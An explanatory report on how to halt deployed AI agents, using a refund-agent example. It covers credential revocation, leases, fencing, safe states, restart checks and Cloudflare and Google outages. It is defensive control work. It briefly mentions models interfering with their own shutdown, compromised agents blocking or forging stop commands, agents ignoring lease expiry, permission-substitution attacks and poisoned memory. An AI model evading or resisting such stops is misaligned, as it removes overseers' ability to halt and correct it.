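| 1-minute credentials, checked offline | 60 s | 1,200 | €18,000 | 5 renewals a second |
| Gateway fetches a list of revoked credentials every 5 seconds | 5 s | 100 | €1,500 | One small download every 5 seconds |
| Gateway asks a central service about every call | 0.5 s | 10 | €150 | 20 checks a second, and a delay on every call |

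The delay from the central check depends mostly on the distance between the agent and the central service. Within one region, a round trip might take 10 milliseconds, so four checks would add 40 milliseconds to a case that takes a minute. If the service is on another continent and a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, they would add 0.6 seconds. Few customers would notice either delay. Kaptein and colleagues also expect checks on each step to take little time compared with the model itself, although they have not measured this. But some agents take thousands of steps. An agent that made 5,000 calls one after another would spend 12.5 minutes waiting for checks at the longer distance.

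A sensible compromise is to check refunds centrally and let order lookups run on credentials that expire after one minute. This reduces the central checks from 20 a second to five, and only the lookups, which don't move money, could continue for up to a minute after a stop. Surapani and colleagues suggest a similar division by risk. But every refund then depends on the central service, so an outage there either stops refunds or lets them through unchecked, depending on how the retailer has configured the gateway.

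Controls on the agent's own machine can be faster still. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA says its Sentry design, which monitors agents from separate hardware, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That would save most of the 30 seconds.

### A stop in seven steps

Perez found no law that specifies the order in which to halt the parts of an agent. Order matters because a step taken too early can remove something that a later one needs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol that first prevents anyone from granting new authority, then makes each service refuse the old authority, and finally accounts for work already under way. Adapted to the refund agent, a full stop could run as follows:

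1. Refuse new tasks and send waiting customers to staff.
2. Block new tool calls at the gateway, and log every attempt.
3. Revoke the agents' credentials and stop renewing them, which also catches programs that bypass the gateway.
4. Settle or cancel in-flight actions.
5. Save the agents' state, queues and logs to storage that the agents cannot change, then shut down the servers.
6. Confirm the halt at each site.
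7. Report who ordered the stop, when it took effect, what got through and what remains unknown.

Software can complete the first three steps within seconds, but settling the actions already in progress may take hours. If money is leaving the account, the operator should block the calls and revoke the credentials at once, then deal with waiting customers.

After revocation, the agent program can no longer look up a refund's status with the payment service, so the retailer needs a separate recovery program, written as ordinary software without a model. Its credential should allow it to look up and cancel refunds but not to pay them. Each approval should also name the exact refund it covers, because otherwise someone could use approval for one cancellation to cancel a different refund. *KedgeFlow* describes a similar attack, in which an agent with valid permission to take a test machine out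 of service presents that permission but names a production database instead.

Operators save evidence before shutting down servers because a shutdown, like killing the program, can destroy it. Ordinary logs should already be copied off the server continuously, so the main thing left to save is the program's working memory. An operator can copy that once the gateway has made the program harmless.

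To confirm the halt, staff need one reading from each place where activity could continue. The AI company's usage records should show no new requests from the retailer's account. The gateway's log should contain only refusals, and the server manager should report zero copies. The payment company's records should show no new transfers.

### Repeating, undoing and delaying an action

When the stop takes effect, some refunds have been sent and confirmed, and others were never sent. The difficult ones are those the agent program sent without receiving an answer. The connection may have failed before the payment service acted or after it had paid, and the retailer can't tell which. Sending the request again could pay the customer twice, but dropping it could leave the customer unpaid.

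Designers solve this with idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether the service receives them once or several times. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is already idempotent, but repeating a €60 payment would send the money twice, so the agent program attaches a unique key to the payment request, such as "order 4471, refund 1". The payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without making a second payment.

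The agent program must derive the key from the case. If it generated a new key after every restart, the payment service would treat a repeated request as a new refund. Keys also expire. If the payment service keeps them for a day and the agent is offline for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, a repeated request will issue a second refund. Before restarting after a long stop, the retailer has to compare its unanswered requests with the payment service's records.

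A mistaken refund may need a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The retailer might charge the €60 back to the customer, correct the stock record and cancel the courier. This does not erase the refund, because the customer sees both entries on a bank statement, may already have spent the money, and may have a legal right to keep it. Compensation can also fail halfway, so each compensating request needs its own key. Staff should decide which payments to reverse, because a large batch of mistaken reversals would be a second incident.

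Other effects, such as the disclosure of personal data, can't be reversed. Perez proposes delaying when an action becomes final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement, keeping deleted files recoverable or making messages wait for release.

Suppose the payment company holds every refund for ten minutes. The recovery program could then cancel all 150 refunds that got through during the 30-second delay, if it acts within ten minutes of the stop command. It could also cancel up to 3,000 refunds, worth €180,000, from the ten minutes before the stop, which matters if the agents were misbehaving before anyone noticed. Every customer would wait ten minutes longer for a refund. Most would hardly care, but the same delay would be unacceptable for an urgent medical message. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them.

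Physical actions are the hardest to undo. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a blocked message leaves no physical trace, while a robot that has dropped an object or hit someone does. They tested a control layer outside the agent that can interrupt a robot's action, return the robot to an earlier state or hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Rival designs that also check actions in advance did equally well at this.

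The layer made a difference when conditions changed while an action was running. Without it, the robot always continued unsafely. Adding it cut that rate to 22.2%, and the system recovered successfully in 90.7% of cases. These results come from simulations, and a 22.2% rate would be unacceptable near people. They still support monitoring an action until it ends, because an action that was safe when approved can become unsafe while it runs.

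### What a safe state is for three systems

In the safe state for the refund agents, no agent can issue a refund, and every refund from before the stop is recorded as paid, cancelled or awaiting investigation by staff. Customers can reach a person, and the system keeps logging. The retailer can leave the system in this state for days if it has enough staff.

A hospital that uses AI to sort patients' messages by urgency has less time. Suppose the AI has been ranking chest pain as routine. Stopping it prevents further mistakes, but the messages it has already misranked stay at the bottom of the queue, and new ones go unsorted. The safe state requires nurses to sort new messages by a written procedure and to recheck recent ones that the AI marked as routine. If 120 messages arrive an hour and a nurse can sort 30, the hospital needs four nurses within minutes, plus others for the recheck.

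Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted. Each sector would have its own minimum, with triage as one example. For the hospital, this would be more useful than a requirement to restore full service quickly, because staff can plan and rehearse the minimum service without the AI.

In a power plant, leaving equipment as it is can be dangerous. Suppose an AI system adjusts the valve that feeds water to a gas-fired boiler. If the AI stops and the valve stays where it was, the boiler can run low on water while the burners keep heating it. A safe stop therefore hands the valve to a conventional controller at once, starting from the valve's current position so that the flow doesn't jump. If that controller is unavailable, a separate protection system has to shut off the fuel. Even after the fuel is off, water must keep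 flowing because the hot boiler continues to produce steam, and the turbine's bearings need oil until the shaft stops turning.

Process plants already use separate protection systems of this kind, with sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a defined state when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. The AI must not be able to change this equipment. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

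### Sub-agents and other firms' agents

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent that it starts or calls on. Revoking the main agent's credential should then invalidate every credential derived from it, as it would in the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes. But a service that checks credentials offline will accept the derived ones until they expire, and a job that another firm has already accepted may no longer need a credential.

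Zhu and Wang use a case like this one to show that an acknowledged cancellation, a revoked token and an exited process do not prove, even together, that an agent's work has stopped. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to collect the broken kettle. The courier's system reserves a van and queues a message to confirm the booking. The retailer then stops its agent. The courier's system acknowledges the cancellation, the retailer revokes the token that started the job, and the refund agent's process exits. All three signs are genuine, but the message was already in the queue, so a program at the courier may still turn the reservation into a booking.

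The common protocols do not provide that proof either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to one another. According to Zhu and Wang, a cancellation in either protocol is a request for cooperation. The other system can accept it while some of the work continues. This is reasonable because a remote job may already be past the point where anyone can cancel it, but the retailer should not treat the reply as confirmation that the work has stopped.

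Zhu and Wang solve this by numbering each period of authority. If the retailer's agents are working under number 7, the stop retires that number so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could act for the agents then installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action authorized under number 7. If the courier's message arrives an hour later, the courier's system rejects it because it still carries that number. The courier's program can keep working for other retailers, whose jobs are authorized by separate grants, whereas killing the program would have stopped their collections too.

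Tests of the protocol covered 17 small scenarios without real outside services. In two runs that relied only on cancellation, and one that retired the authority without installing fences, an action scheduled before the stop still went through. With fences in place, the system rejected the action, including after a restart. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not whether courier and payment companies would adopt it.

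The protocol reports that nothing can still act under the old authority, that something can, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. Empty queues don't either, because a message may be travelling between two firms that have both truthfully reported empty queues. The firms therefore have to match every message sent with one received.

When several firms are involved, "insufficient evidence" may be the usual answer. Surapani and colleagues found that revocation does not propagate between organisations. Some outside agents provide only logs, and Kaptein and colleagues note that logs can be used to detect a violation afterwards but not to prevent it.

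In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, one agent calls another using a role's permissions, without narrowing them for the task. So even within a single platform, an operator who revoked the role to stop one task would also stop any other tasks that depended on it.

Perez found no law that requires firms sharing a deployment to help one another stop it. Perez proposes a binding plan, agreed before deployment by every party whose cooperation is needed to stop it. For the retailer and the courier, the plan should include an authenticated way to cancel jobs, a deadline for doing so and a list of jobs that were too late to cancel. If the courier refuses, the retailer can still limit the damage by letting its agent request collections and having a person or a simple program confirm them.

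### What to check before restarting

A stop should stay in force until an authorized person releases it, as machinery rules require. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate "suspended" and "retired" states for agents, alongside "registered" and "active". Only a suspended agent can return, after checks, but records are kept in both cases. Without separate states, staff might delete an agent to stop it and lose the evidence, or restart one the retailer had meant to abandon.

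Before the refund agents return, the retailer should know why they failed and have evidence that the fix works. It should also have confirmed the halt at every site, since a copy that never stopped would compete with the new ones. These further checks are specific to agents:

- The program, prompts and tools must match the version the retailer has approved. Kaptein and colleagues suggest computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the agent's definition changes, and comparing it with the registered one at the start of every task. A match proves that this is the approved version, but not that the version is safe. Knight Capital's older code would have passed the same test.
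- The old credentials must stay dead. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials when an operator restarts an agent's environment and invalidates the previous ones.
- The tools must not have changed during the stop. If the owner of a tool has added a function, the agent may return with more power than anyone approved.
- The agent's memory and stored documents must be clean, because a malicious instruction saved before the stop could cause the same failure again.
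- Each saved task must still need doing. Staff may have refunded the customer by hand while the agent was offline, in which case resuming the task would pay a second time.

A backlog makes the restart riskier. If customers keep sending 300 requests a minute and staff handle few of them, a two-hour stop leaves about 36,000 cases. Releasing them all at once could overload the payment service and would multiply the losses from any remaining fault. The retailer could begin with three agents, which would pay three refunds a minute, few enough for staff to read each one before payment. It could then add more agents in stages. Anthropic similarly returned Mythos 5 to selected organisations before it restored Fable 5 for everyone.

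## How a stop control affects reliability

Staff can bring stopped agents back in stages only if nothing else restarts them first. Engineers build online services to recover from crashes, lost messages and power cuts without waiting for a person, so the recovery software may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart the agents.

### Recovery features that can undo a stop

Automatic restart can undo a stop, because the server manager replaces copies of the AI system that staff kill. Setting the number of copies to zero prevents this, but the system should also save the stop order in permanent storage, and each new copy should stay halted until it has read a permission to run. Otherwise, a server that was off during the stop could resume work, such as paying refunds, when someone switches it on a week later.

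Failover moves work to another site or supplier when the first one stops responding. If the retailer halts its refund agents in Frankfurt because they are paying fraudulent claims, failover may restart them in Dublin. The stop therefore has to apply to the agent wherever it runs, and the failover software must check for a stop before it moves anything. The software also needs the reason for the interruption, because switching to another model is appropriate during a supplier's outage but not after a run of wrong payments.

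When a gateway refuses every call, agent programs may keep resending their requests, and any still waiting will go through when the gateway reopens. To prevent this, the gateway can return a distinct error code that signals programs to stop retrying, and requests left in a queue should need fresh approval after the restart.

Cached settings are local copies that let a program keep running when the central settings service is down. If the program's copy from yesterday allows refunds, it will keep issuing them even if someone stops refunds today. Cached permissions should therefore expire, but a cached stop should last until someone lifts it.

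The frameworks that developers use to build agent programs have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that contained no model, so any fault lay in the framework. Some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. One design repeated completed actions when a paused run resumed. Five of the frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action went through during the pause. When real models drove the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In realistic customer-service tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

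Khan proposes a gate outside the agent, like the retailer's gateway. The gate blocked all the measured failures as long as no action could bypass it, and it added about a millisecond to each change.

### Delivering a stop when the network splits

In a network split, machines keep running but some can't reach the others. If a split cuts a system off from its stop control, a fail-closed system halts and a fail-open system keeps running. How a stop reaches the system largely determines which happens.

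The most direct method is to push a stop command to every copy. This is fast, but it requires an up-to-date list of copies. A copy cut off by a network partition never receives the command and keeps running, though the operator can see that its acknowledgement is missing. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that if the sender requires a reply from every agent, one offline agent can hold up the whole procedure. If the sender doesn't require one, the offline agent keeps its authority.

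Alternatively, each copy can poll a flag, reading a central "run" or "stop" setting at intervals. Even a forgotten copy will read the flag. A copy cut off by a network split can't, so the designer has to choose in advance what it does. If it carries on with the last value it read, the design is fail-open. If it halts at the first failed reading, every brief network fault becomes an outage. A compromise is to halt only after a few failed readings.

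That compromise is effectively a lease, a permission to run that expires unless it is renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A server lets a computer rely on its copy for, say, ten seconds. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before changing the file. To stop an agent, the issuer stops renewing its lease. An agent cut off by the split will then halt without receiving any message, and the operator can calculate the latest time it will stop.

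A slow clock can make a lease last too long, just as it can let an expired credential still be accepted. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a safeguard for supercomputers in which each machine counts its lease from when it sent the signal to obtain it, and subtracts a safety margin. With a 60-second lease and a two-second margin, a machine that sends its signal at 12:00:00 halts at 12:00:58, even if the reply took five seconds to arrive. For the refund agents, the gateway should time the lease, because a faulty agent program could ignore its own expiry.

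Renewals also have to be frequent enough that one lost message doesn't halt the agent. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for monitoring agents, marks an agent as unreachable after two and a half reporting intervals without a report, to allow for one lost message and some delay. By the same rule, a lease renewed every 20 seconds could last 50. An agent marked unreachable may still be working, though. Only an expired lease, enforced at the gateway, shows that the agent can no longer act through the gateway.

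Designers can combine these methods. The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, notified computers when a file changed and had them check every ten minutes in case a notice didn't arrive. The retailer could push its stop command and use a lease to stop any copies the command doesn't reach.

At the other extreme, the gateway can check every call with a central service. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes such a system and gives another reason to keep the check fast, which is that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

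Parakhin proposes limiting a permission by the number of actions instead of by time. In a simulation of an agent that performed 100 actions per time step, a 60-step lease let through 6,000 unauthorised actions after a stop. A pushed command that took five steps to arrive let through 500, and a permission good for 50 actions let through 50. These totals follow from the assumptions, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic more than it tests the idea, but it does show that a lease short enough for a slow agent may be far too long for a fast one. If each of the retailer's 300 agents needed a new permission after five refunds, at most 1,500 refunds, worth €90,000, could follow a stop, however fast the agents ran. The permission would still need an expiry date, because an idle agent could otherwise remain able to issue its unused refunds for weeks.

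### What a fail-closed stop costs in availability

Availability is the share of time a service works. A service with 99.9% availability is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 8.8 hours.

Suppose the refund service and its stop service are each 99.9% available and fail independently. If the refund service is fail-closed, it works only when both are up:

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001

That is about 99.8%, or 17.5 hours of downtime a year. The stop control has doubled the downtime, even if nobody ever uses it.

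A fail-open design keeps the downtime at 8.8 hours a year, but the refund service would run without a working stop for another 8.8 hours. If emergencies were unrelated to outages, only one in a thousand would happen during those hours. But the same fault may cause both, and an attacker would try to make them coincide.

A lease avoids much of the extra downtime. The stop service is down for about 526 minutes a year. Suppose this consists of 60 outages of four minutes each and one of 286 minutes. If agents hold 15-minute leases and renew them every minute, each lease has at least 14 minutes left when an outage begins. The short outages then cause no downtime, and the long one halts the agents for at most 272 minutes. Total downtime falls from 17.5 hours to about 13.3 hours.

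However, an agent that the pushed command can't reach may keep running until its lease expires. If the command reached none of the 300 agents, the worst case would be €270,000, the same as with 15-minute credentials. A six-minute lease would reduce that to €108,000 while covering the same short outages and adding only nine minutes of downtime in the long one. The retailer should therefore make the lease just long enough to cover its usual outages.

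Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in renewal traffic. In their file system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further.

The retailer could also run three copies of the stop service and require two of them to approve each lease renewal. If each copy is 99.9% available and they fail independently, two or more will be down together for only about 95 seconds a year. Once two copies have recorded a stop, they refuse renewals, and the two-approval requirement prevents a third copy that missed the stop from keeping the agents running.

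All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Copies that run the same software and read the same settings can fail at the same time, as Google's did in June 2025.

### Choosing what happens when the stop control is unreachable

The right choice depends on what the system does. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may act for whom, gives each piece of evidence a maximum age that depends partly on the risk of the transaction. The same principle could set the length of a lease:

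| Use | When the stop service can't be reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | Halt when a short lease expires | Customers can wait, and mistaken payments are hard to recover |
| Looking up orders | Carry on under a longer lease | A lookup changes nothing, and staff may rely on it |
| Sorting patients' messages | Alert nurses at once and hand over before the lease expires | Patients are at risk if the AI can't be stopped, and also if it stops with nobody to take over |
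| Adjusting a boiler's water valve | Switch to the conventional controller | Leaving the valve as it is could be dangerous |
| An agent that can run code and reach the internet | Halt within seconds | It could do a great deal of damage before anyone reached it |

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a stricter control system for agents, which blocks every action if a network split lasts too long, even in medical monitoring or energy grid control. The paper's rationale is that safety matters more than availability, but that reasoning works only where halting is safe or something else can take over.

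### The kill switch that took down part of Cloudflare

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch. According to its post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They began gradually rolling out a change that increased how much of each request the company's firewall inspects. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they decided to turn the tool off.

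Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules. The company had used it several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure, but nobody had applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the other set, then tried to read its results, which didn't exist. This bug, which had been in the code for years, caused an error that made the servers return error pages instead of websites.

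Cloudflare sent the command at 08:47 UTC through a system that updates every server within seconds, without a gradual rollout. The command had reached the whole network by 08:48. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, began reversing the change at 09:11 and had restored all traffic by 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

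Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's blog post, strongly favours kill switches because staff need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. But it adds that every reliability feature makes a system more complex, which can create unforeseen failures.

As its main remedy, Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if servers start to fail. That is sensible for ordinary changes, but a kill switch that takes an hour to reach every server may be useless in an emergency. Engineers can instead install and test the code behind the switch gradually beforehand, trying it on every kind of component it might have to stop. In an emergency, they then change only one setting, which every server has already handled in a test. For the refund agents, this means testing the stop on an agent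 that is waiting for the model, one that is halfway through a payment and one that has started a sub-agent.

When new settings are faulty, Cloudflare now falls back on the last version that worked, a policy it calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. But the last working version may date from before a stop, and restoring it would then restart the agents, so the stop setting has to be separate from the settings that software may roll back.

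### Google's red button and the slow recovery

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud successfully used an emergency off-control, but some customers still waited more than two hours for service. Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within usage limits, much as a gateway would check an agent's actions.

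Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to Service Control that couldn't handle blank fields. Tests during the rollout didn't reveal the flaw, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

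Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The feature had come with a "red button" to switch it off, which was ready to use about 25 minutes after the crashes began and had taken effect everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google had to limit the restarts and divert some of the load, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The incident remained open for 7 hours 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

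Google had built the switch before it was needed, but half an hour still passed between the diagnosis and the switch taking full effect. A plan for stopping an AI system should allow for this kind of delay.

Randomised exponential backoff is a well-known remedy for the kind of overload that occurred in Iowa, but Google had not built it into Service Control. With backoff, a program waits about twice as long after each failed attempt, with a random variation so that thousands of programs don't retry at once. Agent programs need it too, because they may all request new leases in the same second when a stop ends.

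The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages, so Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. If a retailer runs its agents, stop control and monitoring with one cloud company, a single fault could leave it unable to stop the agents or see what they are doing.

Google plans to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if a check breaks. This is reasonable for a usage limit, where the worst result may be that a customer exceeds a quota for an hour. It would be a mistake for a stop control, because a crash of the stop service would release every agent that staff had halted. A gateway that enforces both should handle their failures separately.

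### Protecting the stop control from attackers

Anyone who controls a stop can shut down a business in seconds. An attacker might forge a stop command to cause an outage. An attacker who has already taken over an agent might block a genuine stop or forge the command that lifts it.

A digital signature proves that a command came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it. The signed text should name the system and the action and include a sequence number. Without that number, an attacker could record last month's genuine "resume" command and send it again to undo today's stop. The receiving software stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command with a lower one.

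Attackers can also halt a fail-closed system without forging anything. *EHV* acknowledges that someone who can keep the network split, for example by jamming it, can force every agent in the affected area to halt. It recommends several routes to the checking service and copies of the service in different places. A lease also helps, since the attacker has to keep up the disruption until the lease expires.

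If a system relies on pushed commands to stop, the stop service can't stop it during an outage. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposal for approving agents' actions, notes that when the authority that revokes permissions is unavailable or compromised, permissions already issued can't be cancelled. Short-lived permissions limit the damage from an outage, but don't help against an attacker who controls the issuer and can renew them.

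Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against a mistaken or malicious employee, but it delays the stop. If the second person takes five minutes to answer the phone at night, the refund agents pay out another €90,000. A reasonable compromise lets one person pause payments for half an hour and requires a second to extend the pause or end it early. This limits how long a wrongful stop lasts while still making a wrongful restart difficult. A hospital might want two people even for the first pause, unless nurses are ready to take over.

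Ordinary security can also hinder the response to an outage. Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that its access controls kept staff from the tools they needed during the December outage and an earlier one on 18 November. Some internal systems also failed because they depended on the network that was down. In November, customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had stopped working. Cloudflare has since added backup access to 18 important services and expanded its "break glass" procedures, which give selected staff extra powers in an emergency.

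A stop control should therefore have its own servers, login system and network route, and should not depend on the system it stops. In experiments, models have interfered with their own shutdown, so the control must also be outside the model, with no indirect way for the model to reach it. If the retailer uses AI agents to write and install software, none of them should be able to change the stop service or approve its updates.

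### Rehearsing a stop

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it has an interest in the result, but it had forecast only 60%.

The retailer could begin by testing three of its 300 agents. Staff would send the stop command while the three were busy, then find the last payment in the payment company's records. In a second test, instead of sending a command, they would block the agents' route to the stop service and check that the agents halt when the lease expires. Then they would restart a server to see whether it comes back halted. Stopping three agents for ten minutes delays only about 30 refunds, so the retailer could run these tests every month.

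A drill this small won't reveal problems that appear only at full scale, such as the overload in Iowa. The retailer needs a separate test with simulated customers, in which all 300 agents stop and return.

Drills should also take place under awkward conditions. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at one of its London data centres on 20 October 2026. Staff had disconnected one of the two main power feeds for repairs, and then the other failed. The backup generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on the disconnected feed and wrongly treated the building as supplied. The batteries were designed to last about five minutes and ran out before staff could switch to a third supply. The main disruption lasted just over six hours. The site's staff now practise the emergency procedure twice every shift.

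Cloudflare tested its new emergency access in April 2026 with more than 200 employees. Involving so many people is expensive, but if only a few know the procedure, an outage could happen when none of them are on duty.

### When the model is gone

A company also has to be ready for a stop that someone else orders. ITPro's sources advise companies to list every model they use and the work that depends on it, then prepare a fallback for the most important tasks. The usual fallbacks are an earlier version of the model, a second supplier and manual work.

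An earlier version of the model is the easiest replacement to adopt, because it uses the same connection and contract. It would have worked after the June 2026 withdrawal, when Anthropic left its other models running. But versions from one supplier often share other software. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use. The change disrupted every Gemini model on its cloud platform, including the older ones, for 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud.

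A second supplier protects against that kind of fault but takes more preparation. The same instructions can produce different behaviour in another company's model, so the retailer has to test its refund agent on both models and repeat the tests after each update. The replacement should use the same gateway so that a stop covers it too.

Two suppliers may also depend on the same cloud. Google's June 2025 outage affected Spotify and some of Cloudflare's services (TechRadar, *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, 2025). Backup suppliers may also run short of capacity. In the London power failure, work moved automatically to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. If a popular model became unavailable, its customers would turn to the same few competitors within minutes, and customers with reserved capacity would be served first.

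Manual work is a fallback that needs no model, but it rarely matches the volume. The refund agents handle 300 cases a minute. If a person needs five minutes for each, the retailer would need 1,500 people working at once. A more realistic fallback is an ordinary program with fixed rules, which might pay any refund under €50 once the courier has scanned the returned parcel. Staff could then handle the urgent cases, and everyone else would receive a message with an accurate estimate of the wait.

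Contracts can make some of this easier. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026) that some companies already ask AI vendors for the power to intervene, because they can't unplug a system that runs on someone else's servers. The same contract could guarantee that an earlier version stays available for a set period. It could also require the vendor to give the reason for any shutdown, because failover software needs that information. Large customers are more likely to get such terms. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller firms are also more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, which leaves them more exposed when one is switched off.

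## Deciding when to stop and who decides

Someone has to decide when to send a stop command. Suppose an update to the retailer's refund agents makes them pay some refunds twice. A program tracks the share of refunds that repeat an earlier order number and alerts the employee on duty if it passes a threshold. The employee then has to judge whether the agents are at fault or an unusual number of customers have returned two identical items from the same order. If the agents seem to be at fault, someone with the authority to stop them has to give the command.

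A failure at any of these points leaves the agents running. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails went largely unread, and no rider pressed the stop button on the Massachusetts escalator.

### Where the time goes

The time between the first harm and the halt is spent on detection, decision and propagation. When Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage in December 2025, the company took about 3 minutes to detect the problem and 21 to diagnose it and start reversing the change. The reversal took effect in about a minute. In Google's June 2025 outage, detection took roughly 2 minutes, the decision 23 and propagation 15. The decision took longest in both cases because engineers had to find the cause and prepare a remedy.

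Both outages were obvious because websites and services stopped working. An AI system that makes bad decisions can appear to be working normally, so detection may take much longer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users were often the ones who noticed bad model outputs. Microsoft also took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported, partly because automatic alerts often included a link to a troubleshooting guide. These figures are old, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved. But a wrong decision, such as a mistaken refund, is still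 harder to detect than a server crash because it doesn't produce an error message.

The choice of threshold can also delay detection. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service had failed over the past 60 minutes. Suppose the retailer uses the same rule for repeated refunds, which normally make up 1% of the total. If a fault raises the share to r%, then after t minutes the average over the past hour, in per cent, is:

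((60 − t) × 1 + t × r) / 60

This reaches 4% when t = 180 / (r − 1). If every refund is a repeat, the alarm sounds in less than two minutes. If the share rises only to 5%, it takes 45 minutes.

The agents pay 300 refunds a minute, so a rise from 1% to 5% means 12 mistaken refunds a minute, worth €720. Suppose staff then need 10 minutes to decide, and the stop takes 30 seconds to reach the agents:

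| Stage | Time | Mistaken refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45 minutes | €32,400 |
| Decision | 10 minutes | €7,200 |
| Propagation | 30 seconds | €360 |

Halving the propagation delay would save €180, whereas halving the detection time would save €16,200. The propagation delay matters more when a fault is sudden and software triggers the stop, because detection and decision then take only seconds.

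The retailer could detect the fault sooner by measuring over one minute instead of an hour. In a normal minute, it would expect 3 repeats among 300 refunds. If repeats are independent, an alarm set to go off above 12 repeats, or 4% of refunds, would go off by chance only about once every six weeks, and it would usually detect the fault within two minutes. The same 4% threshold would not work for a shop that pays only 3 refunds a minute, because a single repeat would set off the alarm about every half hour.

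### Kinds of trigger

A share of repeated refunds is only one possible trigger. The main kinds fail in different ways, so a retailer would want several:

| Trigger | In the refund example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Block an agent once it has paid €5,000 in an hour | Misses harm that stays below the limit |
| Statistical drift | Repeated refunds rise from 1% to 5% | Needs many cases and a stable idea of what is normal |
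| Second model reviewing actions | A model compares each refund with the customer's message | May make the same mistakes as the first |
| User complaints | Forty customers report missing refunds in an hour | Misses errors that benefit the customer |
| Outside reports | The payment company notices refunds going to new accounts | Often late, and may not reach the right person |

A hard limit is the simplest stopping rule because it doesn't depend on recognising a fault. Each agent normally pays out about €3,600 an hour, so a limit of €5,000 an hour would rarely interfere with ordinary work and would cap the loss from any one agent. It wouldn't catch an agent that paid fraudulent claims at the normal rate.

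Some harm is visible only in a sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless, but together they could leak data. They propose rules that estimate the probability of a violation from which agent is acting, what it has done so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. But Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For a refund agent that makes a tool call every 15 seconds, that would be about 55 seconds' warning on average, which is enough time for software to stop the agent but probably not for a person to do so.

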